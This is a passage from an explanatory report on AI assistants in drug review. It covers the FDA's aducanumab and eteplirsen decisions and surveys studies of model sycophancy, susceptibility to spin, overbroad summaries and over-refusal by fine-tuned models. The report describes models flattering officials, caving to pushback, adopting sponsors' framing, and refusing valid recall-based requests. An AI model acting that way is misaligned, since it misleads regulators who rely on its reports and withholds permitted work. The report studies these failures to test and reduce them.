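| "In light of the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", Study 103 and the biological effects, is it "reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness"? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

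The wording of the questions favoured the drug. Members were told to ignore the failed trial when answering the first question, and the last presupposed that the exploratory analyses had provided understanding. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* describes a sense in the room that the sponsor was not alone in nudging the favourable study forward. Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* quotes a complaint that the agency's analysis was "terrifically one-sided".

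The committee members did not follow the lead, and according to Alzforum they repeatedly referred to Massie's review in their comments and questions. The written dissent therefore had an effect even though it was in the last appendix, but Massie also presented it to the committee, which made it much harder to overlook.

### From full to accelerated approval

In March and April 2021, the FDA presented the evidence to an internal council of senior scientists. Its members agreed that Study 302 was positive and Study 301 was negative. Most thought the evidence did not justify full approval and recommended a third trial. One argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take a drug that did not help them and could harm their brains.

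Another member suggested accelerated approval, but the council did not discuss it further. Under this pathway, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate, a measure such as tumour size that stands in for what patients care about. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the sponsor must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

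Patrizia Cavazzoni, who headed the FDA's drug centre, supported accelerated approval at a meeting on 26 April. So did the heads of the biologics and cancer centres. The director of the statistics office dissented, saying that the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. On 7 June the agency granted accelerated approval because aducanumab removes amyloid plaque.

Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, told the committee's chair that the committee's doubts about the conflicting trials had led the FDA to reconsider accelerated approval. But at the November meeting, Dunn had said that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", and the agency never asked the committee to vote on using it that way. FDA guidance from 2018 also stated that no sufficiently reliable evidence linked measures such as amyloid to a benefit for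 patients. Three committee members resigned in protest.

The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. The FDA had suggested the broad wording, and Biogen deferred to it. Some of Biogen's leaders doubted that the data supported the wording, but the House committees found a company document stating that there was "NO plan to push back". The FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request a month after approval.

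### What happened to the drug

Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for aducanumab and earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In December 2021, the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines recommended refusing approval. It found that the two main trials had conflicting results and did not accept that removing amyloid had been linked to clinical improvement. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022. That month, Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies.

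In 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The trial will therefore never establish whether the drug works, though the company's decision does not prove that it was ineffective.

### The defence and the critics' replies

The FDA's defenders argue that patients had a fatal, progressive disease and no treatment that slowed it, and that many would accept some uncertainty. A third trial would have taken years. Aducanumab clearly removed plaque, and early trials of two related antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, suggested that removing plaque could slow decline.

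Treating plaque removal as a surrogate for clinical benefit looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021, because the FDA has since approved two other drugs that remove amyloid plaque. Lecanemab received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial verified its benefit. Donanemab received full approval in 2024.

Critics can reply that a benefit from one antibody does not show that another works. Roche's gantenerumab also targets amyloid, and it failed to slow decline in two trials in 2022, although it cleared less plaque than the company had expected. Critics also object to the reliance on Study 302. Alexander and colleagues, quoted in NeurologyLive, warned that choosing the better of two trials after seeing the results risks selecting data because they match what people hoped for. Lecanemab's success does not answer that objection, which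 concerns whether Biogen's trials showed that aducanumab helped patients.

The process has fewer defenders, but there is little sign that it was typical. HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals and found serious concerns about three, including aducanumab. It had chosen ten of the 24 because people it interviewed considered them troubling, so three in 24 probably overstates the rate of serious concerns among all accelerated approvals. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) noted that the inspector general found no malfeasance or systemic problems.

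HHS OIG recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings with sponsors and adopt fixed criteria for when its new accelerated approval council must give advice. By May 2026 the FDA had carried out the first recommendation but not the second, according to HHS OIG's page on the report.

### Eteplirsen: reviewers overruled

Deference to a superior is harder to detect than deference to a sponsor, which patients' records can reveal. A reviewer who adopts a superior's conclusion may support it using only true facts, so comparing the review with the data may reveal nothing. A better check is to compare the review with what the reviewer wrote before learning the superior's opinion, or with reviews by people who do not report to that superior.

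It is hard to say whether the neurology team deferred to Biogen. The team accepted the company's dose explanation, but it had done much of the analysis itself and could have reached the same view on its own. Massie clearly did not defer to Dunn. Cavazzoni had the authority to overrule the statisticians, and doing so openly, with written reasons, was not deference.

The FDA's approval of eteplirsen in 2016 is a clearer example of a superior overruling reviewers. Sarepta developed the drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. The surrogate endpoint was the amount of dystrophin the drug restored. According to HHS OIG, the review team concluded that the increase was too small to be reasonably likely to help patients. The advisory committee narrowly agreed. Three of the six members who voted in the drug's favour were patient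 or consumer representatives.

Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, decided to approve it. She argued that the data as a whole were sufficient, that the disease was rare and fatal with no available therapies, and that the law allowed flexibility in such cases. She also argued that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to continue its research, which may be a serious concern for patients but is not evidence that the drug works.

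The director of the office that led the review filed a formal dispute. He objected to the size of the effect and to Woodcock's conduct, saying she had been unusually involved from early on and had made clear that she intended to approve the drug whatever the team concluded. The commissioner, Robert Califf, upheld the approval and found her involvement appropriate.

The reviewers knew what their superior wanted and still recommended against approving aducanumab, and the dispute put both sides' reasons on record. FDA policy calls for raising such disputes with senior management early, but the head of the agency's office of new drugs learned of this one only around the time the committee's documents were due.

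Eteplirsen's approval also influenced later reviews. A reviewer of a similar drug saw no clear evidence that its effect met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. An assistant that searches for precedents could encourage this deference if it retrieved the approval without the review team's objections. In January 2025 the trial meant to confirm that eteplirsen works was still unfinished, four years after its original completion date.

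### Thought experiment: an official who favours approval

Suppose that in early 2021 an official who wanted to approve aducanumab had asked an AI assistant to draft the case for it. This is a legitimate request, since officials need to see the best argument for each option. A deferential assistant might write, "Study 302 shows a robust benefit, and lower dosing explains the result of Study 301." An assistant that kept the statistician's objection in view might write:

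> This draft sets out the arguments for approval. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than patients on placebo. Study 301 had the same design but found no benefit from the high dose. The neurology reviewers attribute the difference between the trials to lower doses and a few fast-declining patients in Study 301. The statistical reviewer rejects the dose explanation because, after the protocol change in Study 302, the low dose did better than the high dose (Appendix 2).

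To write this, the assistant would have to look for disagreement as well as support, because a search for "the case for approval" would mostly return the neurologists' arguments. It would also have to give Massie's reason, because readers told only that "the statistical reviewer expressed reservations" would know about the dissent but couldn't judge it.

The assistant would then have to keep the objection in when shortening the text. If the official asked for a one-page version and later a single slide, each cut would tend to remove the qualification rather than the main claim. If the official told the assistant to leave Massie out, it could still write a one-sided brief, but it should label the brief as one-sided and decline to present it as the agency's assessment.

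### Thought experiment: an official who favours refusal

Now suppose the official wanted to refuse the drug and asked for the case against it. The assistant would readily include Massie's objection, but it might exaggerate it. Massie argued that Biogen had not shown that aducanumab worked. A sycophantic assistant could instead write that the trials had shown that it did not work, a much stronger claim that Study 302 contradicts.

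To represent the objection accurately, the assistant would have to report that Study 302 met its main goal, and include the pharmacologists' reply on plaque and individual patients. It should also apply Massie's standard to Massie's own suggestion that a fast-declining placebo group produced the benefit, because that suggestion, like Biogen's dose explanation, came from looking through the data after the trial.

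The basic sycophancy test for Elsa would also work here: give it the same evidence twice, and request a draft for approval and a draft for refusal. The arguments should differ, but both drafts should report the results of both trials and attribute each explanation to the same people. If the approval draft left out Study 301 and the refusal draft left out Study 302, the assistant would be selecting evidence to suit the official.

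## Experiments on models that repeat the claims in their source documents

A summary of the aducanumab file could have left out the statistician's objection and still been true in every sentence. Researchers have measured how often language models write misleading summaries, but they used published papers, abstracts and hospital notes instead of drug submissions, and most of the models they tested are now out of date.

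### Why a summary takes on its source's framing

People usually want a summary to be faithful to the text. That works well for a table of liver enzymes, where the text is the evidence. A Clinical Overview also contains the sponsor's reasoning, which a good summary has to include. Sponsors in the European pre-filling pilot could not keep interpretation out of factual sections either.

A faithful summary can still name the sponsor as the source of the reasoning, but it is easy to lose attributions and qualifications when condensing 30 pages into one paragraph.

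Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) suggest in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that training may make models more likely to leave out caveats, because the people who rate the models' answers may prefer confident, broadly useful ones. They did not test this explanation.

### False advice in hospital notes

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and their collaborators tested whether models accept false medical claims in different kinds of text. Doctors took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one invented recommendation into each. One note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. The team also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

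The study appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that it involved more than a million prompts to nine models, while *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports 3.4 million runs on 20 models. Both describe the same three kinds of text.

Overall, the models accepted the false claim in about 32 percent of cases, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The rate was almost 47 percent for hospital notes and 9 percent for Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

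The results support a weaker conclusion, because the claims differed as well as the setting. The Reddit set consisted of common rumours, which a model may have seen debunked in its training data, whereas drinking cold milk for a sore gullet sounds like ordinary advice. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the doctors' short cases, although these were realistic clinical texts too. Isolating the effect of the setting would have required putting the same false sentence into both a hospital note and a Reddit post.

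On the other hand, the basic prompt asked the models to look for incorrect or fabricated information. A reviewer who asks for a summary gives no such warning, so the failure rate could be higher in ordinary use.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45 percent of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25 percent. This difference matters for agencies that run open-weight models on their own servers, as Sweden's does, because small models are cheaper to run. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

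A sponsor's weak explanation also differs from bad advice about milk in the evidence a model needs to reject it. General medical knowledge is enough to reject the advice about milk, but the model needs a patient's record to judge whether a statin injured that patient.

### Spin in trial abstracts

Spin is closer to what a reviewer finds in a submission, since the numbers are usually right and only the selection or wording misleads. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials that had shown no significant effect on their main outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and the other was a neutral version that researchers had written for an earlier study of human readers.

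In one pair, the version with spin concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", while the neutral version concluded that A was not more effective. The cancer had progressed on A at 0.92 times the rate on B, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14, so A might have slowed the disease by about a quarter or sped it up by about a seventh.

Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the ratings by an average of 3.38 points. In the earlier study, spin had raised the ratings of human experts, such as clinicians and cancer researchers, by 0.71 points. All 22 models were more susceptible to spin than the experts.

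Many of the models could recognise spin when asked about it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reportedly Elsa's first model, classified 97 percent of the abstracts correctly. The average was 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when asked for ratings, even the models that were good at detecting spin gave higher ones to the abstracts that contained it.

Part of the gap in ratings arises because the two versions of an abstract can report different results. In a pair about cervical screening, the version with spin reported a favourable result in a subgroup, while the neutral version reported the overall result, which was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the version with spin and 3 for the neutral one. A careful reader who saw only the subgroup figures would probably also have given a somewhat higher rating. The comparison with the experts is still valid because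 they read the same abstracts.

The 22 models also carried spin over into plain-language summaries of the abstracts. Three models rated the benefit described in each summary, and the summaries of abstracts with spin scored between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher, depending on which model did the rating. No human readers rated the summaries.

Yun and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt. They also repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions.

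| Prompt | Effect of spin, cancer abstracts | Effect of spin, other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 points | 1.99 points |
| Rate it, given the correct answer on whether the abstract has spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier answer | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Look for spin first, then rate the benefit | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than for cancer |

Asking a model to look for spin in the cancer abstracts before rating the treatment's benefit reduced the effect of spin on its ratings by about two thirds. All the cancer trials had failed on their main outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether the same prompt would make a model underrate a drug that works. A regulator would need to test the prompt on successful trials too.

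A model cannot use results it does not have, whatever the prompt. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. When given only the conclusions, the best model, o1, classified ten failed trials as successes, though it classified the same trials correctly from the full abstract. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the main outcome. In two others nothing was hidden, but o1 could not tell which treatment was the new one. An assistant would have the same problem if its search step returned the Clinical Overview but missed the study report.

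Models can also help reviewers find spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can detect when a trial's reported outcome differs from the planned one. This would be a natural check for a drug reviewer, who has both the protocol and the study report. All the commercial models that Yun's and Koechli's teams tested now have successors.

### Summaries that claim more than the source

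A model can also overstate a sponsor's claims, which is a different error from deferring to them. In one example from Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, a paper reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A drug label has to be accurate about dose, duration and safety, but the model omitted the first two and added a claim of safety that the paper's conclusion had not made.

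Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles they summarized. They counted a claim as broader than the original if it dropped a limit on which people, or how many, the result applied to, changed a finding from past to present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

Experts had already summarised the 100 medical articles for a journal's digest. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If a fifth of the experts' summaries made a broad claim, about 55 percent of the models' summaries would. Summaries by the Claude models, which the researchers tested only on abstracts, did not differ significantly from the originals, which is modestly reassuring about the first version of Elsa.

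Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. The prompt that worked for Yun's team may have succeeded because it gave the model a specific task to do first, rather than just a general request for accuracy. But this is only a guess, because the two teams measured different errors in different models.

Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless, and they did not check whether the broader claims were justified. "The drug lowers blood pressure" may be a good summary of a large trial in which it did so. But approving a drug is itself a generalisation, from the patients in the trials to everyone who will take it. A reviewer has to decide whether that generalisation is safe, and the decision is harder to notice when the summary already states the general claim.

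In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine. The models rated unqualified claims, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than most scientists did. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. The result suggests a reason models might write overbroad summaries, but the experiment tested only ratings, not whether these models write such summaries.

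### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have repeated either 2025 experiment on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), studied seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another collected evidence against it. A third model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a score of 3 or more counted as a material overstatement.

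For two versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.6, 23 to 32 percent of conclusions reached that level, depending on the set of questions. The range was 45 to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Elsa now uses Gemini as its main model, but Deep Research is a separate product with its own search and instructions, so its results are weak evidence about Elsa.

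These systems often cited documents they had not opened. On one set of questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on search results. The researchers therefore gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Overstated conclusions, GPT Luna 5.6 | Overstated conclusions, Claude Sonnet 5 |
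|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the problem in both models. This supports giving a regulator's model whole study reports, along with instructions for handling conflicting evidence. Without the instructions, connecting the model to the agency's databases might achieve little.

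The percentages are rough. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with 62 percent of the automated judge's findings of material overstatement. The questions also came from general research rather than drug files, where a model can work from a fixed set of documents.

Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models reading research on microbes and cancer sometimes identified crucial limitations that experts had missed. This is hard to reconcile with Musser's remark that AI tools do not interpret the quality of evidence. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared model reviewers with human ones on 504 conference papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores agreed with the human scores more closely than the human reviewers agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835). Making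 unconfident papers sound more confident did not reliably raise the scores that models gave them.

### No test on a real submission

None of these experiments used a drug submission. No published study appears to have measured how often a model reading a submission adopts the sponsor's explanations, and the most closely related studies test other skills.

*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a project that included FDA staff, contains more than 17,000 questions about 700 public drug labels. Ten models answered about 53 percent of the simple factual questions correctly when they had the whole label, and about 80 percent when they had only the relevant passage. With the whole label, GPT-5.2 scored 54 percent and a small Llama model scored 50 percent. This narrow gap between a leading model and a small one suggests that some of the questions are flawed. The team generated each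 factual question from a single section, and another part of the label may support a different answer. The benchmark does not test deference, because the FDA has already approved the text of the labels.

Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, tested a task closer to a reviewer's job. They prompted GPT-4o to act as a regulatory expert and assess the statistical plans of trials for 15 products. They then used ChatGPT and Grok to grade the assessments, so the graders may have missed the same errors as GPT-4o.

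Submissions are confidential, but researchers could start with public material, such as the joint briefing document for aducanumab. They could ask several models for a one-page summary and count how many of the summaries include Massie's objection and his reason for it.

One difficulty is that current models may already have learned about the aducanumab case in training. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* by changing the outcomes stated in abstracts of cancer trials, to see whether models relied on the altered text or on prior knowledge of the trial. Researchers could change the names and numbers in the aducanumab document in the same way. What a model has learned in training about a truly new drug will probably come from the company's own articles and press releases.

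### When the sponsor uses AI too

Manufacturers are building AI tools to analyse their submissions before filing, according to Turow. A company's general counsel told the May 2026 conference that people in the industry already use AI to review promotional material. Some sponsors also draft parts of their submissions with models, but Turow gives no figures for how many do or how much of the filed text comes from a model.

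*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) proposes a system for checking that a trial's tables agree with its data and protocol. Models interpret the documents but do not decide whether a number is correct. Such a system should make reviewers' work easier by reducing copying errors. But reviewers sometimes learn from inconsistencies, such as a patient narrative that calls an injury "possibly related" when the Overview calls it "unrelated". A tool that made the wording consistent without reopening the medical question would hide the unresolved problem from reviewers.

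A regulator's model might also favour text written by a model. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same products and research papers. The models mostly chose the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If models have no such preference, an agency could not avoid the bias by choosing a different model supplier from the sponsor's.

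Models acting as judges may favor model-written prose because it is familiar to them. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites earlier findings that these models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, and model-written prose tends to be predictable.

The preference also appears in GPT-5.5, a newer model. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), research papers by people won only 19 percent of its comparisons with matched papers by models. Two human judges reviewed each of the 15 pairs with the widest gaps, choosing the human paper 17 times and the AI paper 10 times, with three ties. Judges with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The model was most likely to have gone wrong on the pairs with the widest gaps, so the check does not show that its preferences were mistaken in general.

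It is unknown whether any of this affects drug review. A reviewer's assistant normally has to settle conflicts inside one file rather than choose between two companies' prose. For example, a polished Overview may conflict with a trial doctor's abbreviated notes on a case report form, and the experiments did not test which of the two a model would rely on. Researchers could have a model rewrite a sponsor's explanation without changing its content, then see whether an assistant accepts the new version more often.

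### The damaging sentence in the liver example

In the invented arthritis trial, the sponsor's Clinical Overview might describe the three liver injuries like this:

> Three patients (0.15 percent) had concurrent elevations of ALT and bilirubin. All three were receiving other medicines with known hepatic effects, which account for these events. No case met the criteria for Hy's Law.

The middle sentence is the problem because it attaches the sponsor's opinion to a fact that the case report forms confirm. The statement about Hy's Law is true only if that opinion is right, even though it looks like a count.

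A model asked for one line on liver safety might well keep only "No case met the criteria for Hy's Law". That line would present the opinion as a count of zero cases and omit the reasoning behind it. If the model also generalised, as many did in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, the line could become "the drug does not harm the liver", which the sponsor never claimed.

The experiments suggest that the reviewer could improve the request by giving the assistant the three case report forms along with the Overview, and asking it to list the sponsor's explanation for each patient beside the dates and test results before writing anything else. To check the answer for deference, the reviewer could delete "which account for these events" and the statement about Hy's Law, then ask again. If the assistant wasn't deferring to those claims, its conclusion should stay the same.

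## Experiments on models that agree with the person asking

Researchers have also run many experiments on whether models defer to the user, mostly using exam questions, case reports and trivia. They disagree about which models defer most, partly because they applied different kinds of pressure.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose.

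Preference training can reward agreement even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a user writes that a drug is safe and asks for an assessment, and the model generates one answer that agrees and one that raises a problem. A rater who cannot check the facts may pick the agreeable answer slightly more often. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* so that the predicted chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

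P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

If raters choose the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time, that answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of weight β that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 58, so the raters' 60 percent preference could turn a model that agreed half the time into one that agrees 98 percent of the time.

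*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, although earlier research was consistent with that explanation. The paper recounts that Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that dialogue models echo users' stated views, and that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues applied three sycophancy tests to three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

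Models may learn much of their tendency to agree with the user from the example answers used in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that the datasets that most strongly activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy all came from that stage. The models they studied have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial developers may use different data, so the finding may not hold for the models behind Elsa.

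A model may also give way because it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers that went to each option. *H* is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option. On questions about diagnosis, the models switched to it 29 percent of the time when their answers had been unanimous and 40 percent when they had varied. Uncertainty therefore explains some of the switching, but far from all of it.

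### Two names for one drug

A request can contain a false assumption without stating an opinion. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on such requests, using brand and generic names for the same drug, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen (paracetamol). The models were asked to write a persuasive letter warning that a drug had new side effects and telling people to take another one instead, but the "other" drug was the same one under a different name. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, so ignorance cannot explain why they complied.

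GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 pairs of names. Llama 3 8B complied in 94 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in 58 percent. The researchers then added a sentence that allowed the model to refuse, an instruction to recall how the two names were related, or both.

| Model | Refusals out of 50, plain request | Refusals out of 50, with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
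| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | At least 33, without the correct reason |

With only permission to refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, but the Llama models' behavior barely changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to recall facts has a practical weakness, because somebody has to know in advance which fact the request gets wrong. A reviewer who already knew that the statin did not cause the second liver injury in the arthritis trial would not ask for a paragraph blaming it.

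Fine-tuning avoids that problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of illogical requests paired with good refusals, then tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o mini refused 12 of these requests before training and 100 after, giving the correct reason in 79 of the 100. Llama 3 8B went from 30 refusals to 99, with the correct reason in 70. Both models also improved on tests using pairs of names for singers, writers and places, and their scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

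The fine-tuned models also refused some reasonable requests. Of 20 such requests, ten of them based on real FDA drug safety recalls, GPT-4o mini refused five and Llama 3 8B refused eight. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as over-refusal, because the models explained that the request might be unrealistic. A regulator would probably disagree, since a tool that refuses a quarter of valid requests would be a nuisance, and one that treats a genuine recall as possibly false could be dangerous. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rate for GPT-4o mini could be from about 11 to 47 percent.

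Newer models have replaced all five of these. The letter is also a writing exercise, so a model's compliance does not show that it would have endorsed the claim if asked directly. But regulators want assistants partly for drafting, and a false paragraph in an assessment report does the same harm whether or not the model would have endorsed it.

### Four rounds of pushback

Reviewers can also influence an assistant after it has answered. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models' answers four times in a row. The user expressed mild confusion, restated the doubt, offered a personal anecdote and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted. The researchers used 897 case reports that called for a diagnosis and 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts.

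They measured what they call Resistance, the share of cases in which the model has not yet changed its answer after pushback *t*:

*R*(*t*) = (cases with no change up to and including pushback *t*) / (all cases).

GPT-5, for example, kept its diagnosis through all four pushbacks in about 747 of the 897 cases, so its *R*(4) was 83 percent.

| Model | Diagnosis, after 1 pushback | Diagnosis, after 4 | Yes/no/maybe, after 4 |
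|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 94% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 92% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 98% | 85% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 84% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 49% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 5% | 14% |

The Gemini models kept their answers most often overall, and OpenAI's reasoning models were close behind on diagnoses. The two Claude models abandoned more than half of their diagnoses when the user merely sounded confused. Every model except Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better on the yes/no/maybe questions than on diagnoses. Kim and colleagues suggest that a short answer is easier to overturn because the model has less room to qualify and defend it. If that is right, a reviewer should ask the model to describe the evidence on each liver injury before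 asking whether the drug caused it.

The comparison was not entirely fair to Claude, because the researchers limited its answers to 300 tokens (short fragments of text) and left its extended reasoning off, while the other models ran on their default settings. They also had no control condition to show how often a model would change its answer if the user simply asked again. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the pushbacks and judged the answers, though the ranking of the three companies stayed the same when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them instead.

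A model can score high on Resistance without being accurate, because a model that never changes its answers also keeps its wrong ones. On the yes/no/maybe questions, GPT-5 abandoned 88 percent of its correct answers but only 68 percent of its wrong ones. Of the ten models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a correct one. Part of the imbalance may come from the models' tendency to choose "maybe" and then keep it, since "maybe" is often wrong but hard to argue against.

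### Rebuttals and side-by-side comparisons

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the format of a disagreement matters when the arguments stay the same. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers. In the first condition, a user replied to a model's answer with the other model's full reasoning. In the second, the model saw both answers together and had to pick the more accurate one.

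On average, the eight models adopted the opposing answer 56 percent of the time when it came as a reply and 44 percent when they compared the two answers. Llama 4 Maverick showed one of the largest differences (65 against 41 percent), while GPT-4o mini adopted the opposing answer less often when it came as a reply (38 against 46). The comparison also produced better answers. Models gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 24.6 percentage points in the comparison and 21.1 in the reply format.

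A confident tone changed the models' answers more often than an argument did. The models switched 84.5 percent of the time when a user wrote only "The answer should be C", compared with 24 percent when a user formally asked them to assess the same answer, also given without reasons. Some models may have read the confident sentence as an instruction, but a reviewer's blunt correction could have the same effect.

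In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found in medical conversations. The likely reason is that Kim and Khashabi always challenged a wrong answer with a correct one, which gave the model a good argument for changing its mind. The pushbacks in the medical conversations offered doubts and anecdotes whether or not the answer was right. Yielding to evidence is desirable, so a test should not count every change of answer as sycophancy.

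These results suggest that a reviewer who disagrees with a draft should start a new conversation rather than argue with the assistant in the same one. The reviewer should paste in both explanations without saying whose they are, and ask which one the case report forms support. Even asking an assistant to confirm its own answer, which is common advice, can act as mild pushback.

### Newer models, and Gemini in particular

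Recent models seem to resist pressure better than older ones. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in nine scenes in which a user kept insisting, for example, that 5 × 9 is 54 or that the model should write a false doctor's note. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave way less often (a correlation of −0.64 in the first three scenes and −0.69 in the other six). Newer models are also more capable, so the study does not show whether recency or capability matters.

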